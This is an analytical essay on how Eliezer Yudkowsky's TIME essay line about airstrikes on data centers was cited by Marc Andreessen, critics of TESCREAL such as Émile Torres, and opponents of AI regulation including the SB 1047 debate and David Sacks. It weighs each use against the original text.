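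The more harm a false belief could do, the more evidence people should demand before acting on it, so a belief that could justify a war needs far better support than one that justifies an audit. If its holders can't name an observation that would change their minds, they are unlikely to discover a mistake before the bombing starts. Andreessen made the same point to Stratechery, saying that people should not make real-world decisions "just based on speculation". Haldar similarly argues that Yudkowsky would "actually doom humanity for real" to prevent a doom that is still theoretical.

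Both men also thought the ban would require a tyranny. Haldar's scenario begins with inspectors in every data center and chips that report suspicious work to the authorities. Since people can also train AI on ordinary processors, he expects the surveillance to spread to all computing, then to chip factories and heavy users of electricity. Andreessen imagines "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs", though Yudkowsky had written of a rogue data center rather than individual chips. Yudkowsky wanted to stop only large training runs, but his plan included a register of every GPU and a limit on computing power that would fall over time, so it is reasonable to ask where enforcement would end.

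The demand for a test is harder to apply than it looks. When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen answered, half joking, that he would worry if an AI started building its own chip plants or hired a hitman to kill him. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that capable might leave nobody time to react. A useful test has to reveal the danger while people can still switch the system off. Thompson also raised the opposite error. Both men thought the world had overreacted to COVID, but Thompson allowed that they might see it differently if hundreds of millions of people had died.

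Yudkowsky's plan does require somebody to meet the burden of proof. No strike could take place until the United States, China and others were convinced enough to shut down their own largest clusters, at enormous cost to themselves. Andreessen omits this check when he leaves out the treaty. The check is imperfect, since governments can persuade each other of something false. A country that stayed out because it found the evidence weak could still be bombed because other countries found it convincing.

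The burden of proof also depends on the measure proposed. Weak evidence that AI will cause extinction is a strong reason not to bomb anyone, but a much weaker reason to refuse safety tests or reporting rules. Andreessen wants companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" and wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. By treating airstrikes as the position of everyone who worries about extinction, he can hold people who are asking for much less to the standard of proof that a war would require.

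Andreessen does not apply the same standard to his own plan. Yudkowsky wrote in the TIME essay that anyone talking of arms races is a fool. Andreessen closes by calling for an arms race in which American AI achieves "absolute global dominance", eventually inside China too. Such a race between two nuclear powers could also end in war, and his case for it also rests on forecasts about AI.

### Yudkowsky on the word "violence"

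The charge that Yudkowsky called for violence predates Andreessen's essay. In an April 2026 episode of his podcast, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Liron Shapira recalls that Andreessen and others made it on Twitter right after TIME published Yudkowsky's piece. Yudkowsky replied there on March 30, 2023.

He wrote that politics rests on force and that writers should admit it. People who defy a law go to jail, he argued, and if they try to escape, someone will shoot them. He took from the novelist Robert Heinlein the idea that citizens who carry no gun are not morally superior to the police who carry one to defend them, just as people who eat meat ought to be willing to slaughter a chicken. He had named the airstrike so that readers could see what enforcing a ban could require and argue that it was too much. In his view, critics who quoted the line as a call for violence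 were punishing him for being honest.

Yudkowsky also returned to the distinction he drew in February between violence and force under a law. When people say they do not endorse violence, nobody takes them to mean that a victim may not punch a mugger or that governments should abolish taxes. His example was a city council that enforces restrictive building rules, which he considers wrong. The law behind those rules ultimately rests on force, but someone who shot a councilor over them and then said the councilor had been violent would be abusing the language. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or that unlawful force is always wrong, and he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. He added that calling a treaty "violence" might encourage actual terrorism.

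The point about honesty is hard to answer. Andreessen relies on force himself. In his essay, he trusts criminal law to deal with people who use AI for hacking, theft or terrorism, and he looks forward to AI that helps commanders fight wars with less bloodshed. He objects to force for this particular purpose, so the dispute returns to the burden of proof.

Yudkowsky's point about the word "violence" is weaker. Andreessen wrote "physical violence", and an airstrike is physically violent no matter who orders it. Still, "calling for violence" makes most people think of a mob or a lone bomber, and Andreessen encourages that reading by going on to discuss murderous cults.

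Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction, discussed the same question with his guest John Alioto, an AI engineer who considered the TIME essay violent rhetoric. Shapira compared a policy to a tree of possibilities. He agreed that one branch ends in an airstrike and that an airstrike is violence, but he thought it misleading to describe the whole tree by that branch. Alioto replied that Yudkowsky had made no exception for allies and that data centers have people working in them. He asked whether the plan was really to bomb one underneath the Kremlin. Alioto is right about the text, since a friendly government outside the agreement would be as exposed as a hostile one, and the airstrike passage does not mention the people in the building.

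Shapira also altered the original, speaking of force against "a violator of the international democratically voted on treaty". Alioto correctly objected that this misstated Yudkowsky's position, since the airstrike sentence concerns a country that never joined the treaty and the essay does not mention a vote. When Shapira asked whether the policy would at least make sense for someone who expected AI to kill everyone, Alioto agreed that it would but rejected the premise that AI would do so.

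### Later uses

Andreessen kept attacking doomers but did not always bring up airstrikes. He apparently did so in June 2023 on Lex Fridman's podcast. An automated summary of the interview, TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, lists "potential military airstrikes on data centers" beside his warning that policies against AI risk would do "extraordinary damage". The summary is too brief to show whether he quoted Yudkowsky or paraphrased him. When he spoke with Thompson the same month, he made his whole case about untestable beliefs without mentioning airstrikes.

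Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on October 16, does not use the reference either, although it would have fit easily in the section titled "The Enemy". There he puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for a campaign against technology, ahead of "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He also writes that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, which is gentler than what he had written in June. His harshest word is in a passage on medicine, which calls deaths that AI would have prevented if nobody had held it back "a form of murder". This is a much looser use of "murder" than his earlier use of "violence", which at least described bombs. It also raises the question of what a person may do to stop a murder, which critics like to ask Yudkowsky.

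The manifesto ties Andreessen to effective accelerationism (e/acc). He declares his belief in accelerationism and lists @BasedBeffJezos first among his "patron saints". Forbes later identified the pseudonymous writer behind that account, and behind the movement's founding text, as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had started an AI hardware company, Extropic. Although the airstrike line suits e/acc, its clearest early uses come from Andreessen, Solana and Haldar. Verdon's text predates the TIME essay.

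In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Lichtenberg described Andreessen as furious at the "doomer" movement (*Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, 2023). Andreessen and Ellis discussed e/acc in August 2025 (*AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, 2025). The published summary of their conversation does not mention airstrikes. In it, Andreessen again says that AI is best understood as code and compares the worries about it to older debates over nuclear technology.

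The charge of violence came back in April 2026, after the attacks on Altman's home. Shapira reports that Andreessen repeated it, though he only summarizes the tweets. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, counted Andreessen among those who blamed people warning of existential risk. By June, when Andreessen appeared on CSIS's podcast episode *Beyond P(doom)*, he was a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

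Another response to the attacks, Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, relies on a different quotation. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he did not attack data centers himself, he answered that nobody who saw the headline would conclude that AI had been stopped. The post comments that his answer was not "because violence is wrong". This is accurate about the answer but gives a misleading picture of Yudkowsky's views, since he had written in March 2023 that shooting a city councilor harms society even when the councilor is enforcing a bad law.

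## Use by critics of TESCREAL ideologies

Andreessen used the essay's line about airstrikes to argue that people who fear AI belong to a cult, and he wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could. Émile Torres cites the same essay and also uses the word "cult", but wants the companies to stop. Torres counts both Andreessen and Yudkowsky as believers in a posthuman civilization spread across space. Torres argues that people who expect a future of near-infinite value can persuade themselves to let almost everyone alive today die for it.

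Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and published dozens of articles defending longtermism, the view that the long-term effects of human actions are among the most important considerations in ethics. In December 2019 they wrote online that wide acceptance of longtermism would end in catastrophe. The acronym TESCREAL came later, while Torres was curating a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Torres set out the argument about the airstrikes in 2023 in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, whose title comes from a menacing email Torres had received.

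### From Bostrom's arithmetic to the TIME essay

The argument begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Torres takes the term to cover any event that would permanently keep humanity from a techno-utopia, in which trillions of happy digital people live inside computers in space. On that reading, lowering existential risk makes the utopia more likely. Bostrom argued in 2013 that even a minute reduction in existential risk may be better than saving billions of actual lives.

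The reasoning uses expected value, which means multiplying the number of lives at stake by the change in the chance of saving them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an estimate of 10^58 future minds, which Haldar also cited. Lowering the risk to them by one chance in 10^48, a change nobody could ever detect, would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the population of the Earth.

Torres first worried in 2018 about what such calculations might justify, after reading *Here Be Dragons* by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. Häggström felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's numbers literally, because it reminded him of people who excuse mass killing by saying that omelettes require broken eggs. He imagined the CIA telling an American president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out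 humanity. A president who took Bostrom's numbers literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

Torres then presents the TIME essay as a real-life version of the scenario, which Torres calls "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky was advocating. Torres also worries that such ideas are no longer confined to academic papers. After the essay appeared, TED invited Yudkowsky to give a talk, and the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw had him on his podcast.

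The parallel is weaker than Torres makes it. A one-in-a-million threat to the 8 billion people now alive comes to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the roughly 84 million people in Germany, so a president who counted only the living would not order the attack. The order makes sense only if the president also counts the 10^58 possible future lives. Yudkowsky's case rests on people already alive. Near the end of the essay he writes about Nina, a child who might live if governments acted, and about other children who would die though they did nothing wrong. He also proposed hitting one building under a policy that governments would have declared in advance, while Häggström's president destroys a whole country.

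In both cases a government risks mass death because of a forecast that may be wrong. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky, but it is the burden-of-proof objection again and applies whether or not anyone hopes for a utopia.

In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Häggström objected that Torres had repeatedly cited him in a way that suggested he shared Torres's opposition to longtermism. He wrote that Torres showed no sympathy when he complained about this in 2020. In the Truthdig article, Torres does describe Häggström as generally sympathetic to longtermism.

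Longtermists also deny that their case depends on minute probabilities. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a forum post about an earlier essay by Torres, concedes that Bostrom's formulation was very counterintuitive. It then cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that existential risk this century is one in six, and suggests that good policies could reduce the risk by 1 to 10 percent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing a one-in-six risk by 1 percent would save about 13 million of the people now alive, in expectation, without counting any digital minds. Ord's estimate may be far too high, but that is a dispute about the size of the risk and doesn't depend on the value of the far future.

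### "How many people are allowed to die?"

Torres found better evidence of a utopian motive in a social media exchange. Three days after TIME published the essay, someone asked Yudkowsky, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" He answered that there should be enough survivors in close contact to form a viable reproductive population, "with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

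Torres turned the answer into a number. Estimates of the smallest viable population run from about 150 people to a more conservative 40,000, and Torres used the larger figure, which is kinder to Yudkowsky. The world population was then about 8,054,000,000:

8,054,000,000 − 40,000 = 8,053,960,000

By this count, 99.9995 percent of humanity could die. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky would accept more than eight billion deaths "for the sake of" reaching the stars. The calculation leaves out the words "with room to spare", but even with ten times as many survivors, more than 8.05 billion people would be dead.

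The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Yudkowsky described an outcome that would leave some hope. A surgeon who says that a patient can live without legs isn't saying that the legs don't matter, and whether the surgeon may amputate depends on what would happen otherwise. In Yudkowsky's view, all 8,054,000,000 people would otherwise die, and he prefers a world with 40,000 survivors to that, as almost anyone would. Torres's phrase "for the sake of" suggests a different choice, in which eight billion people could go on living if Yudkowsky gave up on space.

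Still, Yudkowsky was asked what is allowed, and he answered without objecting to the word "allowed". One forum commenter had seen no evidence that he advocated a nuclear first strike, but thought the post showed he was willing to accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. Someone replied that this was like ordinary deterrence, in which nuclear powers commit themselves to retaliate even though a government that cared only about the number of human survivors would let an enemy's missiles land and never fire back. Someone else pointed out that committing to a terrible act to make a threat credible differs from preferring the result, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be stating a preference. That is the better reading of the post, which ranks two outcomes, whereas the TIME essay proposes a threat that would work best if nobody had to carry it out.

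Torres is also right that the far future matters to Yudkowsky's answer. If only people now alive count, a war that leaves 40,000 survivors is hardly better than extinction, since the two differ by 0.0005 percent of the population. Someone who would accept such a war to prevent extinction must put a very high value on humanity continuing. Plenty of people who have never heard of longtermism would also value that highly, but Yudkowsky hoped the survivors' descendants would settle space, which is a large part of what Torres means by TESCREAL.

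The post therefore shows that he cares about reaching the stars and would accept a nearly total catastrophe to avoid a total one, but not that he would let eight billion people die to reach the stars if AI posed no threat.

Yudkowsky later deleted the post because, according to the same forum commenter, he worried that some people would read it as advocating a nuclear first strike. That worry was about who would fire first, so he did not retract the ranking by deleting the post. Torres quotes the post without mentioning the deletion, which may have come after the article.

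### Whether a conventional strike is different

Torres describes the essay more accurately than Andreessen did. They mention the international treaty and acknowledge that Yudkowsky proposed conventional first strikes, not nuclear ones. But they describe the strikes as "against countries" instead of a data center, and the risk as a "full nuclear exchange", a phrase Yudkowsky used only to rank preventing nuclear war below preventing extinction.

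After conceding the point about conventional weapons, Torres asks what it matters "if the result is a nuclear war that kills more than 8 billion people". That result is uncertain, because the target country might not retaliate. Torres also cites no study of nuclear war for the death toll. The figure matches the earlier subtraction, which gave the most deaths that Yudkowsky's answer could permit, but Torres uses it here as the number of people the war would kill.

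The question is an odd one for Torres to ask, because they criticize TESCREAL thinkers for a broadly utilitarian morality in which the end can justify the means, and then dismiss the difference between a conventional missile and a nuclear one because the death toll might be the same. Someone who rejects that morality has good reason to care who uses a nuclear weapon first.

Effective altruists argued about the same trade-off as soon as the essay came out, in the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post that quoted the essay at length. One commenter thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99 percent, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like the commenter, put it below 20 percent. Another replied that a 15 percent risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war does.

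Knowing the overall chance of doom isn't enough to decide whether a strike is worth the risk of war. If the war would kill nearly everyone, which is the worst case, a strike saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of war. For example, if destroying a particular cluster would lower the risk from AI from 15 percent to 14, it would not be worth a 2 percent chance of such a war. One participant asked how likely a war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data center and how much of the risk from AI the strategy would remove. Yudkowsky gives neither number in the essay.

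Another commenter thought the essay showed why people should reject "naive utilitarianism", in which someone does crazy-sounding things because a quick expected-value calculation favors them. This is close to Torres's diagnosis, and the comment came from within one of the movements that Torres says are dominated by such reasoning.

### The Wuhan remark

Torres also questions whether Yudkowsky supports only force under law. The Truthdig article quotes Yudkowsky's statement that he had "at no point uttered the words 'b*mb datacenters'" and had never called for individual terrorism. He repeated this denial three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

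Torres quotes the denial alongside Yudkowsky's answer when asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan center that was studying pathogens in 2019. Yudkowsky put the chance that the center had killed a few million people at roughly 50 percent, a reference to the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. If he could bomb it secretly, he wrote, "I probably do and then throw up a lot". If people were going to see it, he thought the bombing would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AGI, because nobody would know why he had done it. He added that he could think of better uses for the hypothetical time machine.

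Torres calls this "a moment of honesty" and accuses him of talking out of both sides of his mouth. The two statements are strictly compatible. The second is about a laboratory, not a data center, and with the time machine he would know about the pandemic, which nobody did in 2019. A thought experiment about undoing a past disaster is very different from a call to attack anyone.

Even so, the remark damages his defense more than the airstrike sentence does. In the essay, governments act under a treaty and announce what they will do. In the remark, one man sets off a bomb in secret, and the obstacle he mentions is his reputation. The line about throwing up suggests that he would find the act horrible, but he says he would probably do it. Critics can fairly conclude that he does not rule out secret violence in every imaginable case, as he had admitted in March 2023 when he allowed that one could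 make a case for John Brown. But they can't conclude that he favors attacks on AI companies, since he has repeatedly called such attacks useless and wrong.

Torres's remaining evidence comes from the leaked minutes of an invitation-only workshop on AI safety, held in Berkeley in late 2022. One suggestion was to build bombs in a cabin, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski had, and "mail them to DeepMind and OpenAI lol". Another was to kill all AI researchers. Torres acknowledges that nobody can tell how serious the participants were and that MIRI was not directly involved, but partly blames Yudkowsky for making such talk normal. Yudkowsky's general pessimism may have contributed, but the TIME essay can't have, because he published it months after the workshop.

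### Brennan's objection

Torres treats seven movements as one. The writer Ozy Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that this groups together people who want opposite things, such as Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

Brennan does find some use in the label. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to the agreement a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats about voting and equality before the law. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting the rest, when many effective altruists worry about AI without caring for transhumanism. *Remarks about longtermism*, a forum post about an earlier essay by Torres, similarly objects that Torres mistakes one brand of technological utopianism for longtermism as a whole, though it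 admits that some early longtermists invited the confusion.

The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen seriously weakens Torres's argument from the airstrikes. If both men hope for a future among the stars, and one would bomb a data center to stop AI while the other wants an arms race to build it, then that hope alone doesn't lead to support for airstrikes. They differ on whether AI will kill everyone. Brennan similarly argues that Torres's quarrel with longtermists over climate change is more about the facts of AI than about philosophy. Torres could reply that the prospect of a glorious future raises the stakes for both men and makes extreme measures easier for them to accept. Andreessen's talk of "murder" gives that reply some support.

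Brennan also defends the nuclear trade-off as ordinary statecraft. NATO's help for Ukraine may have made a Russian nuclear strike more likely, but few people think NATO should have let the invasion go unopposed. In Brennan's view, Yudkowsky's reasoning is "no different" from calculations that policymakers have made since 1945. This goes too far, because arming an invaded country is not the same as bombing a nuclear power on its own soil. One of the effective altruists who called the plan insane had already rejected the comparison with Ukraine for that reason. Brennan is right, though, that accepting some risk of nuclear war doesn't show that someone belongs to an apocalyptic cult.

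Enforcement is the most awkward point for Torres. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan has "no idea" how anyone would enforce it without some form of military threat. Someone who favors a ban can tolerate a few cheats if each does limited harm, but the harm Torres has since described leaves little room for tolerance. *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) warns that even a superintelligence "aligned" with TESCREAL values would probably cause human extinction. The subtitle of *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (2026) includes the words "past time to shut them all down, now", which are very close to the title of the TIME essay. Torres may intend only that governments close the companies within their borders, which would not require bombs. But anyone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction whether or not alignment succeeds still has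 to decide what to do about a country that refuses to close its companies.

### Later critics of the movement

Gebru and Torres set out the TESCREAL thesis formally in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. The paper traces the values behind that goal to eugenics. This is a claim about intellectual history, and its truth does not depend on what Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes.

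The science journalist Adam Becker (2025) criticizes many of the same people in *More Everything Forever*. Explaining the book's thesis in an interview, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he said the ideology gives its believers "moral absolution" and promises escape from legal and ethical limits. Torres has the same worry about ends and means, but Becker's examples are people who are building AI or want more of it. Altman has suggested building a superintelligence and asking it how to fix the climate, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued for using even more energy to get there. These examples fit the charge better than the TIME essay does, because both men would accept definite harm now in return for a speculative benefit, while Yudkowsky wanted to give up the benefit until somebody could make superintelligence safe.

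Criticism of the movement surged in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The heads of several AI companies then called for a slowdown. The essays that followed drew on a wide range of evidence, of which the airstrike sentence was a small part.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) uses the one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as her example of earlier alarm. Heads of the major AI companies had signed it, which supported her argument that talk of extinction helps executives avoid questions about the harm their products already do. The TIME essay would have been a poor example, since its author wanted to close those companies' data centers. Lennard calls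 the warnings "millenarian", as Andreessen had, although she writes from the opposite side of politics and counts data centers among the things people have good reason to oppose.

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) describes how rationalists live, including a solstice ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, at which nearly five hundred people contemplated the end of humanity, and workshops that some former participants considered coercive. Whether or not his conclusions are right, such evidence is more relevant than a proposal for a treaty to the charge that rationalists are a cult.

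Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, links to the TIME essay from a caption that calls something Yudkowsky said "a very weird thing to say". Greenwood compares AI safety researchers to people who ignore drones falling on shoppers because they fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones themselves. Greenwood uses the essay as evidence that a small Bay Area circle has forgotten how to talk to everyone else, and does not claim that Yudkowsky wants mass death. This charge is more modest than Torres's and easier to defend, since many of Yudkowsky's sympathizers also thought the essay would alienate people. But an odd proposal can still be correct, and the joke about the dogs works only on readers who already think superintelligence is about as unlikely as dogs growing thumbs.

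## Use in lobbying and political argument over AI regulation

Lobbyists had been fighting since 2023 over who should write the rules for AI, the subject of Greenwood's joke about weirdos. There is little sign that they used the airstrike sentence much, though it looks well suited to that fight. Its clearest appearances in writing for policymakers are in two think-tank papers, from June 2023 and May 2024. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute in Washington, wrote the first and co-wrote the second. Opponents of regulation mostly argued about costs, open-source software and rich donors when they fought particular bills and candidates, and their usual insult was "doomer".

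### Two papers for policymakers

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) argues against pauses, bans and a global regulator for AI. Early in the study, Thierer describes the Future of Life Institute's open letter and then says a "prominent AI ethicist" went further. He means Yudkowsky, whom he names there only in a footnote. In Thierer's paraphrase, Yudkowsky suggested that governments should consider airstrikes on data processing centers, "potentially even with nuclear weapons".

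Thierer's paraphrase keeps governments as the ones acting, which many other versions omit, and "should consider" is a fair rendering of "be willing to". But it leaves out the ban that the strikes would enforce, and it repeats the nuclear misreading that Yudkowsky had publicly corrected about two months earlier. Thierer's next sentence is about people who want to limit how large an AI model companies may build without a regulator's approval. His paragraph therefore puts a six-month pause, bombing and a licensing rule together, although he adds that these are distinct issues.

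Thierer's case against a global ban doesn't depend on the misquotation. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. In early 2023 the UN's nuclear inspectors reported that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing in Libya. Thierer argues that if governments can't keep track of drums of uranium, they will hardly manage to control algorithms.

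Yudkowsky also expected holdouts, and the airstrike was his way of dealing with them. Thierer replies that preemptive military action can be as risky as doing nothing, but he doesn't rule out every kind of force. He discusses Stuxnet, the computer virus, probably built by the United States and Israel, that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. He concludes that action by one or two countries "may be necessary in certain limited instances", when a threat is clear and immediate. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how clear the threat from AI is.

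The second paper, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), quotes Yudkowsky accurately. It is a primer on what they see as an unreasonable public and political fear of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, and Taylor Barkley was director of public policy at the Abundance Institute, which also opposes strict AI rules. The paper lists Yudkowsky first under "Notable Examples of Extreme Rhetoric". The quotation runs from the shutdown of the large GPU clusters to the airstrike and includes the multinational agreements, so a legislator who read only that page would understand the proposal better than most people who know only the shorthand.

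The rest of the list is more misleading than the quotation. It includes the neuroscientist Erik Hoel for suggesting that activists vandalize the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. It also includes the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks for describing how AI might replace or destroy humanity, though the passages quoted under their names propose no policy. Someone skimming the list could conclude that airstrikes, vandalism and a theory about evolution are parts of one program.

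The primer then says that some ideas from people focused on existential risk "now serve as the baseline in public policy debates". Its examples include tracking chips, making sellers of computing power identify their customers, capping the computing power behind AI models and licensing developers. These examples do overlap with the TIME essay, since the passage quoted earlier in the primer also calls for tracking every GPU and capping computing power.

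Other details in the primer weaken the connection. A footnote credits the customer rule partly to Microsoft, which was not trying to shut the industry down. The governments and lawmakers in its examples also had other concerns. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy. Senator Josh Hawley wanted a licensing system, but his stated reasons included privacy, children and foreign adversaries. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues themselves describe these risks as "more mundane than" superintelligence.

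The U.S. House of Representatives also lists Thierer as a witness at an Oversight Committee hearing in June 2025, though the listing doesn't show that he used the line there.

### California's SB 1047

California's 2024 debate over SB 1047 gave opponents of AI regulation an opportunity to use the airstrike line. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone attack critical infrastructure, and to report safety incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, wrote that the bill had "galvanized" a debate about innovation, safety and how much AI regulation should be left to the states.

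The main published arguments against the bill were about its effects on business and research. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), opponents stressed the testing requirements and warned that compliance costs could cripple startups. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters in which they said little about the whistleblower protections. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill treated startups that build their own models more harshly than big companies that adapt existing ones.

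R Street had used the airstrike line a year earlier, in Thierer's study, but took a different approach to SB 1047. Its *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that the bill would gradually phase out such models near the frontier and hurt safety research, which depends on them. Barkley later signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and Wiener called the veto "a missed opportunity" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

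The airstrike line is probably a poor fit for a letter about a bill, because the recipients can check the bill and see that it contains no treaty or ban and doesn't involve the military. A general paper about the mood of the AI debate has no such text to contradict it, and neither does social media, where some of the fight over SB 1047 took place. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, describes Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as confrontational and dishonest and says it got most of the attention on Twitter. Someone there may well have brought up the airstrikes. But the same account calls the firm only one of several major opponents, and perhaps not the most influential.

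One tweet from that summer shows how opponents could tie the bill to extremists without mentioning Yudkowsky. Fortune (2024) reported that after seeing a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote, "EA just doing EA things." Some of those supporters received money from Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype.

### From a testing rule to an airstrike

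Tan left readers to complete the argument, which goes roughly like this. A bill would make companies test their largest models. Some of its supporters fear that AI will cause human extinction, or take money from people who do. Yudkowsky shares that fear, and he would have states bomb a data center that defied a worldwide ban. So the bill is a first step toward his plan, or at least its supporters want more than they admit.

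Parts of this argument are reasonable. Laws change after they pass, and the people who pushed for them usually push for the changes too. A rule requiring companies to report large training runs needs someone to define "large" and someone to collect the reports. A later legislature could turn the reporting threshold into a limit on computing power and then lower it, as Yudkowsky proposed to do with his own limit. Opponents of SB 1047 complained that its thresholds could change.

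Premises also matter, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to be satisfied with a safety report. MIRI says openly that it wants a worldwide shutdown, and a legislator who hears from a group with that goal should ask what it will want next year. Lobbyists of every kind prefer to present themselves as moderates. Shared donors and staff are weaker evidence than a stated goal, but they can help show which groups are likely to work together.

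SB 1047 could lead to an airstrike only if the United States and China adopted Yudkowsky's ban and some other country then defied it. California's legislature has no power over any of this, and different people could refuse at every stage. An opponent needs to explain how a testing rule makes those later decisions more likely, not just point out that one person would welcome them all.

Supporters of the same bill can also want quite different things. Geoffrey Hinton backed SB 1047 but had not called for airstrikes. Guilt by association would also count against the bill's opponents. Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, but nobody can infer from his talk of "murder" what a startup founder worried about compliance costs thinks of safety testers.

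A legislator who distrusts a bill's supporters can check the bill for a clause that would let them go further, such as one that allows an agency to lower a threshold on its own. Such a clause is a reason to amend or reject the bill, whoever wrote it. Without one, the supporters will have to win another vote to go further.

### The "doomer industrial complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, relied on association much more than Tan had. In mid-2025 he warned of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" run by effective altruist billionaires who wanted global control of AI. He said Barack Obama had served its purposes by sharing a forecast of job losses. Sacks's allies favored a provision, then before Congress, that would stop states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years.

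By November, Sacks had shortened the name to "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that it had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. As evidence, Sacks cited surveys in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm. He blamed the gap on "propaganda money".

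Sacks got the sum from Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk. She sees them as a movement that donors built from the top down, and she traces much of their money to a few people with ties to effective altruism: Tallinn, the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. By late 2023 she estimated that effective altruism had given the field half a billion dollars, and by 2025 her estimate was more than $1 billion. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest source.

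The 2024 primer lists Open Philanthropy as the main funder in 2022 of the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. It also lists Buterin's gift of $665.8 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. The primer describes two ways to profit from fear: "Panic-as-a-Business", in which nonprofits raise money to prevent extinction, and "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise the power of their products by warning about them.

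Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks", and said it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made it sound. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. He added that some rich people's belief that a danger is serious isn't an argument against taking it seriously.

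The donors and their money are real, and they are a fair subject in an argument over who shapes public opinion. Sacks has much less evidence for his further claim that the money produced the distrust. A survey comparing two countries can't show why they differ. If a campaign about godlike AI had turned Americans against the technology, godlike AI should be high on their list of fears. Adelstein said it was not, though he cited no survey. Roytburg also notes that Open Philanthropy pays for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make little sense if it were trying to close them.

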